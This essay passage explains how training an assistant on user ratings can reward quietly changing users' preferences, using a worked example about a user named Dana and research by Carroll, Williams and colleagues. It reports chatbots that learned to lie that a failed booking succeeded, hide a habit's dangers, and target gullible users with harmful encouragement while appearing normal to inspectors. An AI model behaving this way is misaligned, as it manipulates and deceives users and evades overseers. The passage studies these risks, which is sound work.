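Suppose that Dana rates every answer from 0 to 100, and that her assistant could describe the Garden hotel in two ways. Both descriptions are accurate and lead her to the same booking, and she would rate either one 70. But one adds that nobody minds a small room on a short trip. If she reads that one, she becomes slightly less demanding about rooms and rates each later answer of the same quality 0.1 points higher.

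If the developer trains the system on her rating of this answer alone, the two descriptions tie. If it also counts her next $H$ ratings, the totals differ:

$$\text{plain description: } 70 + 70H \qquad \text{softening description: } 70 + 70.1H$$

The description that makes her easier to please wins by $0.1H$. It would win even with a push of 0.001 points, since nothing outweighs it. Nobody at the company has to want Dana to lower her standards. If the assistant softens her a little in each of 100 conversations, she will rate the same quality of answer 80 instead of 70, which is the 10-point total from the table above. To a developer looking at the ratings, the assistant would seem to have improved.

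Even if Dana rated the softening description $c$ points lower at the time, it would still score higher overall whenever $0.1H$ was larger than $c$. Over 100 later conversations, it could be rated almost 10 points lower and still have the higher overall score.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences and a system that can move her from one to the other but not back. If her long-run average approval would be higher after the move than the best the system could achieve without it, training over a long enough period favors the move.

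Counting only immediate ratings to avoid this creates other problems, as Carroll and colleagues show. Clickbait gets clicks today but reduces trust later, so a system that counts only today's clicks favors it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A person also usually rates an answer after reading it, so even a single rating can reward an answer for winning her over by flattery or by hiding information. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines a related mechanism, in which people's ratings skew the training reward and the model's behavior shifts with it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training on ratings.) Asking Dana again later may not help either, because by then she would sincerely report her lower standards.

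"However small" is true of the arithmetic, but real training is noisy. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, then by Lewis and Rao's formula a developer would need about 500,000 users in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 points in one later rating. Training can respond to differences that aren't statistically significant, but a signal that faint could easily get lost among stronger ones. A company with hundreds of millions of users has a much better chance of picking it up than a small one.

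In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The model almost always behaved acceptably at first, but it learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. When a flight booking failed, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to try to change what the user wanted by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

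In the setting closest to Dana's, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterward. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and far more users tried it. The researchers call this setup unrealistic because they decided in advance that the users would enjoy it.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded a chatbot therapist for encouraging harmful behavior. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering the training data with another AI helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation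 in others.

Because no real people took part, these experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many users do. They also used strong incentives rather than a push of 0.1 points. Companies mix user ratings with other training signals, some of which penalize this behavior.

Human influence can also be reinforced by its own success. Waiters learn which remarks earn tips, television networks drop programs with poor ratings, and popular songs in the music experiment gained listeners because they were already popular. A follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), found that distorting the popularity figures weakened the link between songs' appeal and their popularity, and led people to download fewer songs overall. But a waiter's conscience and boss can restrain him, and he sees each customer for only an hour. Training can give an assistant a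 profitable habit that no employee thought of, and the assistant can use it with every user for whom it works.

### Switching, competition and earlier monopolies

Skeptics have several replies to these differences, one of which is that users can switch assistants. Dana can replace an assistant more easily than a spouse. The risk that users will leave discourages influence they notice and resent, such as clickbait or an obvious sales pitch. But it has little effect on which answer an assistant gives when two would please Dana equally. She also has less reason to leave an assistant that has made her easier to please.

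Another reply is that developers compete. Hayek's defense of advertising relied on competition, since he thought no single producer could determine what people want. Reason magazine quotes the working paper on Fox News, which found that the channel's effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, "consistent with competition reducing the media effect". This fits Hayek's view, though towns with many channels may differ in other ways, and their residents may have watched less Fox News.

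Competition might help less among assistants than among news channels, depending on what the assistants compete for. News channels attract viewers partly by disagreeing with their rivals. If assistants all compete for approval, each developer gains by using softer descriptions, and one that refuses will have slightly less satisfied users. Competition on accuracy would work better, but only if people can tell which assistant is more accurate.

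Rival assistants could also cancel each other out if their slants differ. They do differ in some ways. In the Yale study, ChatGPT recommended a candidate about twice as often as Claude once voters had shared their views. But the three assistants in the study of value priorities pushed in the same direction, perhaps because they all had the same instructions. Even if their slants were random, Dana would benefit only if she consulted several assistants. By the formula above, dividing her 100 questions equally among three would reduce the typical total from 10 points to 5.8.

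The last reply is that a single newspaper or broadcaster has dominated what the public read or watched before. Many towns had only one local paper, and some countries had only one television channel for decades. Concentrated influence therefore did not begin with AI. But this history is not very reassuring, because governments often required dominant broadcasters to be impartial.

The slant of a newspaper or broadcaster is public. Anyone can read or watch it and complain, and economists could estimate the effect of Fox News by comparing towns that had the channel with towns that didn't. Conversations with an assistant are private, and it can treat two users differently. In the therapist simulation, an inspector posing as an ordinary patient would have received sensible advice.
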